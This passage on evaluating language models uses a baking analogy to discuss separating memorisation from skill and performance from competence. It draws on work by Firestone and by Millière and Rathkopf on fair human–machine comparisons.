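Suppose a tester has 500 old recipes and 20 new ones, and the true success rates are 90 and 75 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 0.097 and the power is about 46 per cent, so the tester would miss a 15-point advantage from memorisation more than half the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a new sample should be the main test if it is large enough to be informative, and that a smaller one can't separate skill from memory. They acknowledge that their own post-cutoff samples are often small.

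A recent date also doesn't make a recipe new to the model. Next year's Victoria sponge will probably have the same ingredients as this year's, whereas nobody can know next year's growth rate in advance. The tester would therefore have to check the contents of even a recent recipe.

### When failure does not show a lack of ability

A model can fail a test even though it has the ability being tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes competence, which is underlying knowledge or ability, from performance, which is what somebody does on a particular occasion. It gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists show them an object that floats without support, they stare at it for longer, which suggests that they expected it to fall. Their poor control of their hands had hidden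 this knowledge.

With an open model, the tester can measure a rough equivalent of the baby's stare. The model may copy "2 tablespoons" because the user asked for a copy, but have given "tablespoons" a very low probability when it reached that word on the card. The tester can compare this with the probability of "teaspoons" in the same place. A much higher probability for "teaspoons" would show that the amount was unexpected, but not whether the model's prediction came from memory or from some grasp of what baking powder does.

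Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers often accept this distinction when a model succeeds but forget it when a model fails. In one study they use as an example, people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in complicated sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. The models did as well as people or better when another researcher gave them a few examples.

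Firestone suggests three ways to make such comparisons fairer: give machines human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. In the sponge tests, people should answer in writing, without an oven or a web search. If they have paper for their calculations, the models should be able to reason before answering. Both should get the same practice question. The task might also be adapted by letting American bakers work in cups, since an unfamiliar unit could keep them from showing what they know about cakes.

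The tester also needs to specify who the people are. Professional bakers, home cooks and people who never bake would give three different baselines, and Ivanova warns against treating any one group as typical of humans.

Weak arithmetic can make a model's failure misleading. A model that multiplies 225 by 1.5625 and writes 340 g has chosen the right factor but made a slip, while one that writes 281 g has probably chosen the wrong factor. Giving the model a calculator would separate the two problems. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over a similar problem in puzzles that use a rearranged alphabet. Some researchers took poor scores as a sign that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Others replied that the puzzles required counting letters, which the models did badly without a tool.

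However, such explanations could excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf's account implies that one should be accepted only if the extra demand actually lowers performance and is separate from the ability under test. In the tin test, multiplication is separate from that ability, and the calculator would show whether it lowers performance. Knowing that the middle of a cake stays cooler than the oven is part of understanding baking, so a model that overlooks this in the powder test can't be excused in the same way.

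Making a test fairer can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, which might be due to their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore tried to teach a chimpanzee called Nim sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which Firestone regards as much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak. Similarly, suppose a model has answered the simple questions about the new powder correctly, practised on a different invented ingredient and had time to reason. If it still folds the powder in with the flour, a lack of understanding becomes a much more likely explanation.
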